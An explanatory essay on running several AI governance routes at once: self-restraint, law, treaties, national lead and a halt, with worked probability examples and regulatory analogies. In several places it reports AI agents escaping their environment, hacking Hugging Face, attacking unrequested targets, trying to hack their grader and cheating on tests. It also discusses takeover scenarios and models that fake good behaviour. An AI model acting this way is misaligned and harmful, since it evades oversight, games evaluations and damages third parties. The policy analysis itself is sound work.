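# Running several AI governance routes at once: when they help each other, when they compete, and what fast pushes cost

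## The main routes to safer advanced AI and how they came to run together

AI governance is the set of laws, agreements and company practices that people use to try to control how companies and governments build and use AI. Much of the field concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It also concerns the prospect of superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the leading developers, openly aim to build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work.

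People disagree about what could go wrong, and some commentators doubt that superintelligence is close. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists four dangers: people could lose control of AI systems whose goals differ from theirs, terrorists or careless users could cause mass harm with AI, great powers could go to war over it, or an authoritarian regime could use it to make its rule permanent. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects loss of control by default.

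Several efforts to prevent these outcomes are under way at the same time. A route is a distinct way of trying to make the transition to advanced AI safer, with its own actors and tools. Most of the debate is about five routes.

### Five routes

Under company self-restraint, a developer limits what it trains or releases without waiting for a law. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has built its strategy on this idea. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a "race to the top" in which one company shows that a careful practice is commercially possible and rivals copy it to compete for staff and customers. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice decided their choice, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in it. This is an executive's account of his own firm, and he concedes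 that the strategy works best for the leading company, whose position also speeds up everyone else.

By December 2026 the route had produced some restraint. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development that summer after its AI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Anthropic gave outside evaluators employee-like access, and a White House accord urged similar steps on the rest of the industry. But competition limits how much restraint labs will accept. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing agreement among developers that a slowdown might soon be necessary and that no lab could slow down alone.

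Domestic law solves that problem within one country because it binds reluctant developers as well as willing ones. In the United States, the states moved first. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), published by the New York State Assembly and written by the lawmakers behind what they call the three strongest state laws of this kind, treats recent reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies as a warning shot. Federal rules on frontier safety were still only proposals. For example, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, reports the New Jersey Democrat's call for mandatory rules, especially on national security, critical infrastructure and biosecurity. A national law doesn't bind foreign developers, so many of its supporters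 also want a treaty.

An agreement between the United States and China, which other countries could join, would weaken the argument on each side that slowing down lets the other win. The most detailed design is Plan A in *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit. The two governments would declare their stocks of AI chips, admit each other's inspectors and then raise the permitted level of AI capability slowly and in step. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, thinks China might accept because it shares many of the same fears and, being behind, would gain from an agreement that kept the two countries level (*Introducing Plan A*, 2026). Dario Amodei also wants coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", and stresses how hard it is to verify compliance (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). By December 2026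 the two countries had taken steps towards a hotline for AI incidents, but neither had accepted a limit on the pace of its own development.

Others favor keeping a lead over rival developers or countries, because the leader could use that time to work on safety. A country 18 months ahead, for example, could pause for six months to do so and still be first. The main tool is export controls, which are legal limits on selling advanced chips, or access to them, to another country. Anthropic argues that a shortage of computing power holds Chinese labs back, and that they have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in the controls and copying from American models on a large scale. It says the US and its allies may secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act against both. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it competes with those labs, so the estimate is worth checking,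 though that interest doesn't prove it wrong. In December 2026, the controls were in force and the US government was still tightening them. A more ambitious version of this route, in which the US government itself directs a race to superintelligence, had not replaced development by private companies.

The remaining route is to halt frontier AI development. In a global pause, governments would agree on a halt and verify it. A ban would prohibit some or all of that development by law, in one country or in many. MIRI and the campaign group PauseAI support a halt, and MIRI wants it to last until researchers have justified confidence that they can resume without catastrophe, which could take decades. Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build the technology first, and he thinks that careful developers can make it safe. The route has had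 public advocates since at least 2023. By December 2026, there was a bill in the US Congress to ban superintelligence, but no agreement between governments.

### How researchers have grouped the routes

The routes are categories of activity. Researchers more often compare whole strategies, each of which combines several activities, and three sets of labels recur.

In 2024, the research group Convergence Analysis distinguished three strategies. Under cooperative development, national and international rules give trustworthy developers an advantage, which they use to build AI that protects society against dangerous systems. Under strategic advantage, the United States or a group of allies takes over the AI companies, in law or in practice, and speeds up development to reach a dominant position before any rival. Under a global moratorium, states slow or stop frontier development above some level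 of capability.

The Convergence researchers concluded that the best strategy depends on how much time remains and how hard alignment is (making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend). Long timelines and easy alignment favour cooperative development. With less time, strategic advantage becomes more attractive, because conventional regulation may arrive too late. If alignment is very hard, a moratorium looks best, because nobody wins a race to build something nobody can control. Two people who agree on every fact about current policy can therefore back opposite strategies because they disagree about alignment. The researchers also judged cooperative development the easiest strategy to implement and the easiest to switch away from.

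Barnett and Scher, who name the Convergence analysis among the closest earlier works to their own, describe four scenarios for how governments might respond:

- Off Switch and Halt: countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development on demand, and later use them.
- US National Project: the US government races to superintelligence and tries to establish control over AI development worldwide.
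- Light-Touch: governments leave most decisions to the companies.
- Threat of Sabotage: countries hold AI capabilities down by threatening to disrupt each other's projects, or by actually doing so.

The two researchers rate the risk of losing control of AI as low under a halt, medium under mutual sabotage, and high under both a national project and a light touch. They also give a halt a medium risk of locking in a bad political order, and describe it as difficult to implement, slow to deliver the benefits of AI and incomplete as a strategy. Since MIRI already favoured a halt and expects uncontrolled superintelligence to be fatal, the ratings follow from that expectation and are not independent support for it. MIRI's *Summary* compares the world of April 2026 to the Light-Touch scenario.

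The AI Futures Project compared its Plan A with four alternatives for the United States, and *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) gives definitions from that comparison. Plan A is a verified slowdown by international agreement, with nearly all AI research open to inspection. In Plan B, the US sabotages China's AI programme to widen its lead and uses the extra time for safety. In Plan C, the leading company gives up part of its lead for safety work, and a variant, C+, adds domestic regulation and measures such as export controls. Plan D is a race at close to full speed, with a small share of resources, at least 1%, for safety. Plan S is a shutdown in which frontier capabilities stop advancing for at least a few years.

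Eli Lifland, who wrote the comparison, estimated the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI at 72% under Plan A, 50% under Plan B, 40% under Plan C and 25% under Plan D. He was "very much not confident" in the exact figures, but he was confident that Plan A beats Plans B to D. Hamamoto reports that five of the project's members put the chance that Plan A will actually happen at 3 to 15%, and Plan D at 25 to 50%. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in a summary of their interview with the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, give 5 to 20% for Plan A or something like it. All these numbers are informed guesses by people who recommend Plan A but do not expect it to happen.

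The letters can be confusing because one member of the same group had already used them in another sense. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorted plans from A to E by how much political will exists to reduce the risk. In that paper's Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power, whereas the 2026 Plan D describes a national choice to race. From here on, the letters have their 2026 meaning.

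The table sets the three schemes against the five routes.

| Route | Convergence Analysis | MIRI | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company self-restraint | Part of cooperative development | Light-Touch | Plan C, or Plan D if the restraint is slight |
| Domestic law | Part of cooperative development | Light-Touch, if the law is mild | Plan C+ |
| US–China or wider agreement | Cooperative development, or global moratorium if it stops development | Off Switch | Plan A |
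| National lead | Strategic advantage | US National Project | Plan B; Plan C also uses a lead |
| Ban or global pause | Global moratorium | Halt | Plan S |

The schemes match only loosely. Threat of Sabotage has no row of its own, because it describes rivals restraining each other by force, whereas in Plan B one country attacks the other's programme to get ahead. Domestic law strong enough to hold back a company's training runs has no proper place in the MIRI scheme. Export controls help to preserve a national lead, belong to Plan C+, and are among the tools the Convergence researchers list for a moratorium, so knowing that a politician supports them is little help in working out which strategy that politician has in mind.

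All three schemes also present the strategies largely as alternatives, with some paths from one to another. In political practice, however, people in 2026 increasingly backed several at once.

### How the routes came together in 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a short statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that the tools are needed because every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signatories.

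The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both their companies endorsed the request. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a count showing that about 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, as did 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The presence of senior signatories probably matters more than those percentages, since they have a say in how fast their companies move.

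Asking for tools first allowed people with very different views to sign. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, only that a plan for one should exist. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thought the world might soon and urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Nate Soares of MIRI objected that the wording achieved this breadth by being less candid. He pointed out that a phrase like "emerging risks" could refer to the security breaches of that summer or to machines replacing humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought it was right, because the immediate request made sense on either reading. He seems to be correct about preparation, but the ambiguity will be a bigger problem when someone has to decide whether to use the tools. The request is close to what MIRI calls an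 off switch, which its researchers had also proposed to build before anyone agreed on a halt.

Amodei's September essay went further and called for an actual slowdown, for two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Left unchecked, this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their performance. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

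Amodei also had an answer to a question that earlier calls for a pause had faced, namely what anyone would do with the time. In 2023, he argued, models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. The models of 2026 could deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers had something worth studying, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The argument depends on companies actually spending the time that way. He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

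1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators continuing access, like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law would otherwise stand in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies seek coordination with authoritarian governments, with close attention to verification.

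Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. In November, Amodei outlined five principles for a law on frontier AI. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, put them through tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep recursive self-improvement from running its full course, and would control the pace of frontier development as a whole. He announced voluntary first steps by Anthropic towards the same framework, and repeated that the US should pursue coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls".

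That programme draws on four of the five routes and rejects the fifth. Its parts may support one another. Evaluators inside a company could show legislators which rules are workable, and a country that has learned to inspect its own developers has more to offer in a negotiation about inspection. The parts may also conflict. Export controls could lead China to negotiate or convince it that the United States only wants to win. A voluntary commitment could make a law easier to pass or remove the pressure to pass one.

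This raises the questions of when progress on one route makes another more likely to succeed, when it gets in the way, and how anyone could tell the difference. Speed is a separate concern. People on every route believe that time is short, and a hurried push can do damage even when only one route is involved, for instance by alarming a rival into racing or producing a law that nobody can enforce. Two badly matched policies can also undermine each other when nobody is rushing, so coordination and patience address different problems.

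## What it means for two routes to help or hinder each other

When people say that two routes conflict, they may mean that one adds less alongside the other than it would alone, or that it damages the other. Leaving aside the extra effort, pursuing both routes can be worse than pursuing one only if one damages the other. A definition from economics distinguishes these two kinds of conflict.

### Complements, substitutes and interference

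Take a domestic law and an international treaty. Let V(a,b) be the value of pursuing them, where a is 1 if people pursue the law and 0 if they do not, and b does the same for the treaty. Value could mean many things; here it is the chance of a safe transition to advanced AI. V(1,0) is then the chance with the law alone, and V(0,0) the chance with neither. The two routes are complements if

V(1,1) − V(0,1) > V(1,0) − V(0,0).

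The law and the treaty effort are substitutes if the law adds less when the treaty effort is already under way than it would without it. If the law adds the same amount either way, people can judge each route separately.

Rearranging gives V(1,1) + V(0,0) > V(1,0) + V(0,1), which stays the same if the law and the treaty are swapped. So if the treaty makes the law worth five points more, the law does the same for the treaty, even when only one of them visibly helps the other.

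The idea comes from the study of how firms combine labour, machines and other inputs. Economists call it supermodularity when having more of one input makes the others more productive. Dziewulski and Quah credit Topkis (1978) and Milgrom and Roberts (1990) with proving that such inputs are complements. In *Supermodularity*, a set of lecture slides based on Milgrom's teaching, Yildiz separates two senses of the word. One activity may make another possible, or may only make it more rewarding. In AI governance, inspectors might make a treaty possible, whereas public worry about AI only improves the odds of a law that could have passed anyway.

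One route interferes with another if it lowers the other's chance of success. For example, a treaty campaign interferes with a law if it makes the law less likely to pass or to work. Unlike complementarity, interference need not be mutual.

### An example with numbers

Suppose that either the law or the treaty would be enough for a safe transition, that neither affects the other's chance of success, and that a safe transition is impossible if both fail. Using invented figures, say the law has a 30% chance of success and the treaty 20%. Both fail with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 44%.

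The law alone has a 30% chance of success, and adding the treaty raises that by 14 percentage points. The treaty would have added 20 points on its own, so the two are substitutes by the definition above. The missing 6 points are the chance that both succeed (0.3 × 0.2), when one would have been enough. The treaty is still worth pursuing unless a 14-point gain is worth less than the effort it takes.

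Now suppose the treaty campaign changes the law's chance of success to p. The chance that at least one succeeds becomes 0.2 + 0.8p. The pair does worse than the law alone only if the campaign cuts the law's chance from 30% to below 12.5%. The campaign might instead help the law, but the two become complements only when p rises above 37.5%.

| Law's chance while the treaty campaign runs | Chance that at least one succeeds | Relation between the two |
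|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | Worse than the law alone |
| 12.5% | 30% | The treaty campaign adds nothing |
| 30% | 44% | Substitutes, with no interference |
| 37.5% | 50% | The two values simply add up |
| 45% | 56% | Complements |

The margin for harm is wide because the treaty itself has a 20% chance. If the treaty had only a 5% chance, the pair would be worse than the law alone as soon as the law's chance fell from 30% to about 26%. In general, if a strong route has chance p and a weaker one has chance q, adding the weaker route breaks even when it lowers the strong route's chance to (p − q)/(1 − q). The less likely a route is to succeed, the less it can harm other routes and still be worth adding, so a long shot needs to be nearly harmless. This matters for the most ambitious proposals, such as Plan A, which its own designers think unlikely to happen.

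### Routes that need each other

The law and the treaty were substitutes because either was enough, but the result changes when success requires both routes. A treaty to limit AI development achieves little if neither side can check the other, and inspection methods achieve little without an agreement to inspect. Suppose that neither alone gives any chance of a safe transition, but that together they give a 25% chance. Someone who assessed each on its own would cancel both and lose that chance.

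International efforts to stop oil tankers from polluting the sea ran into this problem. Gunningham and Sinclair's *Designing Smart Regulation*, an article on environmental policy, draws on a study by Mitchell of treaty penalties for deliberate spills. The penalties failed almost completely, largely because governments could not monitor ships at sea, and some also lacked the resources or the will to enforce them. A later regime required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. It worked well despite the cost of the equipment, because shipowners could not operate without shipbuilders, insurers and the societies that certify ships, and these groups had no interest in evasion. Other people could easily check whether a tanker met the requirement, and a duty like that may be a more promising model for AI than a strict promise with inspectors added later.

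Policies that cover different dangers do not necessarily complement each other under this definition. If the harms are separate and simply add up, preventing one is worth the same whether or not anyone prevents the other. But people often call AI policies complementary when they mean only that the policies cover different dangers. For example, *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of controls on AI systems at the point of use, presents such controls as a complement to export controls and to rules built into hardware. Used alone, the point-of-use controls would miss the most capable adversaries.

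Policies become complements if any one unaddressed danger could cause a catastrophe. Suppose there are two independent dangers, each with a 50% chance of doing so. With no policy, the chance of avoiding both is 25%. Removing one danger raises it to 50%, and removing the other raises it to 100%. The second policy adds twice as much as the first, whichever comes first. People who think AI poses several fatal risks therefore have a strong reason to want several policies, and a reason to worry about a programme that stops halfway.

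### Routes that fail for the same reason

The earlier calculation also assumed that the law and the treaty succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that both need a president willing to restrain AI companies, and that the treaty succeeds only when the law does too. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 30%, the same as for the law alone. If the treaty succeeds only when the law fails, the chance is 50%. The separate chances are 30% and 20% in both cases, so they are not enough to work out the value of pursuing both.

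How much safety extra layers of protection add depends on how independently they fail. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends several independent and overlapping layers for AI, an approach engineers call defence in depth. It compares them with vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together reduce infection although none works perfectly. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows why independence matters. If ten safety measures each fail 10% of the time, independently, they all fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail on the same occasions, the ten together still fail 10% of the time, which is worse than a single measure with a 1% failure rate.

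Dung and Mai then checked whether seven technical alignment methods might fail under seven conditions. The three methods that are cheapest to add to current training all rely on feedback from people or other AI systems, and they shared almost every weakness. For example, all three could fail if a system learned early to fake good behaviour, or if judging an answer was no easier than producing one. The two methods with the fewest weaknesses would be expensive or produce less capable systems. The analysis is theoretical and covers a small selection, and they call it exploratory.

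Governance routes may follow a similar pattern. Voluntary commitments and light reporting laws are fairly cheap for companies, but both depend on their cooperation, so both could fail when competition is fiercest. Dung and Mai also give a reason to combine technical work with political action. Sudden jumps in capability could defeat most of the methods they examined, and private companies are unlikely to pay for the safest ones if that means falling behind. Pacing AI development would ease both problems.

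Shared weaknesses are easy to miss before an accident. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes a bomb falling from an aircraft that was breaking up. This single accident defeated three of the bomb's four safety mechanisms. The break-up made two useless, and the fall disengaged another.

AI could add a weakness if companies and inspectors both use it for checking, because an inspector whose model is similar to the company's could miss the same flaws. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which examines AI systems that write, protect and test software, different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. A model that judges others also tends to favour those that resemble it.

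Extra protection can reduce safety. After the September 2001 attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could backfire, because a larger force is more likely to include a traitor, guards may slacken if they expect colleagues to act, and people who feel better protected may take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security force in *How a System Backfires* (2008) and found support for the first two effects but not the third.

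How serious these problems are depends heavily on the assumptions. In one of Sagan's models, a single guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The force is most effective with two guards, at 84%, and useless with six. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) changed the loss from 15 points to 15% of each guard's current effectiveness. The force reaches about 92% with five guards and declines only slowly as more are added. With a loss of 5%, it climbs to nearly 100% and stays there.

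Bunn also described ways guards help each other. Some guards at American plants had said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and a larger guard force might make them stand and fight. Facilities with more staff can also make sure nobody handles a critical task alone. Sagan is right that more protection is not automatically better, but his argument does not show that less would be safer. Bunn notes that Sagan did not recommend against adding guards.

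### Three channels between routes

Routes can affect each other by drawing on the same resources, supplying each other with something useful, or changing how rivals and opponents behave.

The shared resources include money, expert staff and political capital (the favours and goodwill that politicians use to get a measure passed). An expert who spends a year inside a company as an evaluator cannot spend that year designing treaty inspections. Bunn saw similar pressure at nuclear plants after 2001. Facilities that needed guards quickly were competing for the same recruits, which could lead to weaker background checks and less training. Interviews with guards gave some evidence that this had happened. But a new campaign takes people and money from an old one only if the old one would otherwise have had them. A donor who supports a ban on superintelligence might never have paid for work on auditing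 rules.

Unlike staff time, one output can often serve several routes at once. For example, a company, a national regulator and a treaty body could all use the same method for checking what a data centre is doing. *Beyond Training* finds that a lack of readiness limits control in all four of its scenarios, which differ in who holds authority, and concludes that work on readiness would help in every one. An output can also supply the missing part of another policy. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a statute may create a duty but leave its operation to later rules, and that nobody can carry out the duty without institutions and budgets. Funding an agency may therefore do more to make an existing safety law work than passing another one would.

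Government can help an industry regulate itself by providing a credible threat. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to improve its own safety practices. Gunningham and Sinclair rank it among the most effective self-regulation schemes anywhere. Even so, some plants ignored its advice and the disapproval of their peers. After five years of frustration, INPO turned to the federal regulator, which had the power to shut a plant down. The regulator also benefited, because INPO could handle advice and early warnings. AI companies that set common standards will probably have the same problem with rivals that refuse to follow them.

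Reactions to one route can hinder another, even when the two share no staff or money. Maas's *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance* lists 15 approaches to governing advanced AI, from delaying it to helping a chosen developer build it first. When a reader replied that people should do more or less all of them, Maas agreed that a mixture made sense under uncertainty but pointed out that some approaches work against each other. Backing one favoured developer conflicts with building a coalition of several. People who want rules written for future AI would talk to policymakers openly about human-level systems, while others would rather avoid the subject for now.

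The same policy can work through all three channels. The outside evaluators at Anthropic, for example, may inform legislators, but they also use up scarce expertise and might persuade some legislators that no law is necessary, a form of crowding out. Finding out whether evaluators help a law overall requires comparing all three effects.

### What environmental policy adds

Environmental regulators have long combined voluntary schemes, legal limits, taxes and subsidies. Gunningham and Sinclair sorted such combinations in *Regulatory pluralism* (1999) and related work. They found that some pairs help each other in any setting, while others obstruct each other in any setting. They also found that some incompatible pairs can work if governments introduce them in the right order, and that the results of other pairs depend on the circumstances.

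Their main example of a pair that always works well is voluntary action combined with legal limits on pollution. Under a programme called 33/50, the US Environmental Protection Agency encouraged companies to reduce toxic releases below what the law required. The legal limits still applied to everyone, so companies that declined to take part could not pollute more. The benefit depends on the voluntary target being stricter than the legal one. If both demand the same thing, the voluntary programme at best duplicates the law. Legal requirements to use a specified technology also leave companies little room to do better. For AI, this suggests that a law should set a minimum level of safety and let developers go beyond it. If the law instead prescribed one particular test, voluntary efforts that would have helped could be wasted.

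Their example of an incompatible pair is a carbon tax and a rule that dictates how energy-efficient each company must be. A tax saves money because companies that can cut emissions cheaply make most of the cuts, but the rule takes away companies' choice of how much to cut. The pair might still reduce emissions, but at a higher cost, so whether the policies are incompatible depends on what V measures. A government that cared only about emissions could reasonably keep both. People in AI governance will often disagree in the same way, since a combination that slows innovation may look like a failure to an economist and a success to a supporter of pacing.

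In other cases the result depends on the surrounding policies. Australia made voluntary agreements with industry to reduce greenhouse gases while also giving generous tax subsidies for diesel fuel. The voluntary agreements were not flawed in themselves, and the remedy was to remove the subsidy.

Gunningham and Sinclair normally recommend that governments use the smallest set of measures that will do the job, and turn to stricter ones if it fails. Companies can cope with only so many requirements, public money is limited, and some tools clash. They make an exception for irreversible or catastrophic harm, where waiting for a mild measure to fail is too dangerous and using several measures at once may be better. Many people see advanced AI as such a case. The exception justifies starting several routes together, but incompatible routes will still hinder each other.

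Gunningham and Sinclair (2017), in *Smart regulation*, complain that policymakers adopted the name of their approach but often chose a "grab bag" of tools without checking how they fitted together. A more important limit for AI is that their scheme mostly describes a government dealing with companies under its own laws, so it offers little guidance on how a rival country will react.

### Can anyone measure these effects?

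The transition to advanced AI will happen only once, so nobody can compare how it goes with and without a treaty. A sceptic could therefore fairly call every value in the definition a guess. Other fields have estimated the effects of combined policies, with mixed success.

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) how much six policies would reduce the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, both individually and together. The median expert estimated a 25% reduction from a crisis communications network, 20% from reviews of safeguards against accidental use, and 50% from all six together. The superforecasters' figures were 15%, 10% and 42%.

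If the two favoured policies worked independently, the experts' figures would imply a 40% reduction from those two, with only a modest extra benefit from the other four. The superforecasters' figures would imply a 23.5% reduction from the same two, so the other four would account for a much larger share. These calculations are rough, because the median answers to different questions may come from different people. The forecasts are also opinions, mostly from people in the United States and Western Europe, and nobody can properly check them against events for decades. Still, respondents had to state their assumptions, and the survey showed where two well-informed groups disagreed. Researchers could run a similar survey on AI, asking for all four values in the definition and whether campaigning for one route changes the odds of another.

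Climate researchers have come closer to measuring how policies work together. Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, examined about 1,500 measures in 41 countries. They first searched emissions records for sudden large falls, without using policy information, and then looked for measures introduced within about two years of each fall. They found 69 large falls, averaging 19%, and matched 63 of them to at least one policy. Two or more policies coincided with 70% of the falls.

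That figure does not prove that combinations work better. Countries with many policies will often have two in place when emissions fall, whether or not both contributed, and we would also need to know how often combinations achieved nothing. Comparing the same tool alone and in a mixture is more informative. A summary by 10 New Insights in Climate Science, *Policy mixes outperform standalone measures in advancing emissions reductions*, reports that bans, building codes, efficiency rules and subsidies either achieved larger cuts only in combination or had smaller effects alone. But Stechemesser told Cosmos, for *Mix of climate policies more effective for emissions reductions*, that it is still hard to separate the effects of individual measures within a mixture. For example, earlier studies credited most of the fall in emissions from British power stations in 2015 and 2016 to a minimum carbon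 price, but Britain had also tightened pollution standards, supported renewable energy and announced the end of coal power.

Researchers cannot copy this method in AI governance, which has far fewer cases and no agreed measure of success, but they can study smaller questions. Bunn proposed using mock attacks on nuclear sites to learn how the size of a guard force affects its performance. Governments could similarly use trial inspections of data centres to learn whether a treaty would be verifiable. Researchers could also track whether staff leave one route for another, or whether legislators cite a voluntary commitment when they vote against a law.

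Some decisions do not need precise figures. In the law and treaty example, anyone who doubts that the treaty campaign would cut the law's chances by more than half can support both without knowing the exact damage. But with a 5% long shot, a loss of four points is enough to reverse the answer, and no existing method could estimate the damage that closely.

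## Which route to take first, and which choices can be reversed

People who support several routes still have to choose which to take first, and that choice can rule out later ones. A choice has option value if it leaves other choices open. Option value matters most when people expect to learn something important before they must commit, such as how hard alignment is.

Another example with invented figures shows the effect. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. Cooperation between developers and governments leads to a safe transition 80% of the time if alignment is easy, but only 10% of the time if it is hard. A long halt works 50% of the time either way. Someone who had to commit to one route today would choose the halt, since cooperation averages only 45%. But if people can start with cooperation, find out how hard alignment is, and switch to a halt if it is hard, the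 chance of a safe transition is 80% in the easy case and 50% in the hard one, or 65% on average. Cooperation is then the better first step.

The 65% holds only if the switch to a halt always comes in time. If the probability of that is t, the overall chance is (45 + 20t)%, so starting with cooperation beats an immediate halt only if t is above 25%. If a halt that starts after cooperation has been tried works only 30% of the time, t has to be above 50%.

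### Which strategies can turn into which

Convergence Analysis compared how easily each of its three strategies could turn into the others. It found cooperative development the most flexible. Governments can tighten their controls on frontier models until they amount to a moratorium, or one country can give up on cooperation and try to get far ahead. A race for national advantage is much harder to leave, because a country that has just tried to dominate its rivals will struggle to convince them that it wants a treaty. A moratorium can turn into cooperation if states lift it gradually, and some proposals plan for this. Convergence Analysis considered a switch from a moratorium to a national race infeasible.

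That last judgement seems too strong. Governments leaving a collapsed treaty would distrust each other, and if factories had kept making chips, those governments would have a stockpile of unused hardware to race with. Countries can also change strategy without deciding to. The Convergence researchers themselves warn that cooperative development could slide into a race for advantage if the leading projects are all in one country and there is no global coordination.

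A national project is still flexible in some ways. As a single government project, it can change its technical plans quickly when it gets bad news, and Barnett and Scher describe how it might turn to a halt if continuing looked too dangerous. But it would then be imposing the halt on everyone else from a position of dominance, which they consider more likely to end in authoritarian control than a halt that many countries had agreed to and enforced together.

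Besides flexibility, the Convergence ranking also depends on how hard alignment is and how soon advanced AI arrives. The researchers score alignment difficulty from 1 to 10. At levels 1 to 3, current training methods are enough. Levels 4 to 7 need methods that are still experimental, and levels 8 to 10 need fundamentally new ones, if alignment is possible at all. The researchers measure timelines by the years until AI can fully replace a remote worker. If that is more than 20 years away, they favour cooperation at every level of difficulty. If it is less than five years away, they lean towards national advantage when alignment is moderately hard and towards a moratorium when it is very hard. They rule out cooperation on the shortest timelines because the temptation to race or cheat would be too great. If advanced AI arrived as early as 2027, they would consider a moratorium even with fairly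 easy alignment, because society would have had no time to prepare for misuse.

These judgements are not based on measurements. The researchers assumed that all three strategies were feasible and that the reader had no prior preference among them, which they admit is unrealistic.

They were also writing in 2024, for timelines of about three years to more than 30. More recent estimates are mostly at the short end. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, reported in August 2026 that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expected to automate AI research fully by 2028. It also cited a simple forecast from METR, a group that tests AI models, in which AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Automating AI research is a slightly different milestone from replacing remote workers, but if these dates are roughly right, we are in the part of the ranking where cooperation does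 worst, and there is less time to use its flexibility.

### Can a failed moratorium be worse than none?

The Convergence researchers regard a moratorium as the safest of the three strategies if it works. They also think a failed one could be much worse than no attempt. Their argument has four premises, the last of which they leave unstated:

1. A failed moratorium slows frontier development without stopping it everywhere.
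2. It slows the most advanced and careful developers most.
3. The other two strategies need those developers to be ahead. Under cooperative development, they build defences before dangerous systems spread. Under strategic advantage, a Western project has to stay in front.
4. Losing that lead does more harm than the extra time does good.

Whether careful developers lose most from a failed moratorium depends on how it fails. A campaign that never produces a law or treaty slows nobody down. The argument that careful developers lose most is strongest against a single company pausing alone, because its less careful rivals carry on. A national law holds back careful and careless companies alike, so it mainly benefits developers abroad. Under a well-inspected treaty, only those who cheat without getting caught benefit.

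A careful developer's lead is worth little if nobody can control superintelligence, a situation the Convergence researchers themselves call a "suicide race". The argument is therefore strongest if alignment is difficult but possible, because then care makes a difference. MIRI's researchers, who think alignment may take decades, could accept that careful developers would lose their lead if a halt failed, but still consider the attempt worthwhile.

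Slowing American developers would probably slow Chinese ones too. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put the US lead at about four to eight months, but they think much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They estimate that if American developers stopped, China would need about a year to catch up. These figures suggest that without new American work to draw on, Chinese developers would move at between a third and two-thirds of the current frontier pace. The essay *America First* (2026) starts from the similar premise that only one country can produce a frontier model, and asks whether the United States could therefore pace AI by itself. It could for a while, if the estimate is right. A halt of a few months would do less harm than the failed-moratorium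 argument suggests, but after about a year the lead would be gone.

MIRI proposes building its off switch well before anyone has to decide on a halt. Governments would know where the large stocks of AI chips were, be able to check what they were being used for, and settle in advance who could order a shutdown and how to respond to violations. This would make it less likely that anyone could evade a halt, because governments could test the inspections before relying on them. People could also support the plan without agreeing on the danger of misaligned AI, since the same equipment would help against terrorists and the theft of models.

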